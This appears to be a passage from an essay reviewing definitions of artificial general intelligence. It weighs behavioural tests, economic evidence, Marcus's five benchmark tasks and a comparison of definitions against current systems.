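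This is a good reason to test systems under changed conditions, because a different process may fail where a person would not. The orbit model, for instance, made accurate predictions but failed on a new task that required the force. But that failure also showed in the model's behaviour. If a system kept succeeding under every change anyone tried, it would be hard to deny that it had general intelligence merely because it worked differently from a person.

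Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support of the traditional meaning, but that definition is based only on a system's success, regardless of how the system achieves it. It therefore supports their demand for breadth but not their objection to judging by behaviour. Marcus is also one of the 33 people who wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which likewise tests what a system can do.

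Their economic evidence is less direct. They cite an estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite reports that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Firms may be slow to adopt a capable system because of cost, law or habit, so low returns don't show that the system lacks ability. For this reason, Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

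Morris and colleagues list five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022 as a more concrete criterion: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. They reply that failing some of these may show that a system is not an AGI, but passing all five might not be enough to show that it is one. The cooking task also requires a robot, which their own definition of AGI does not.

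Aguilera Briones applied several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. Levels of AGI, the ten-ability list and Chollet's definition did not, and definitions based on economic value were inconclusive without evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI have risen greatly since then, so reassessing the claim under Chollet's definition would require new evidence about how efficiently current systems learn.
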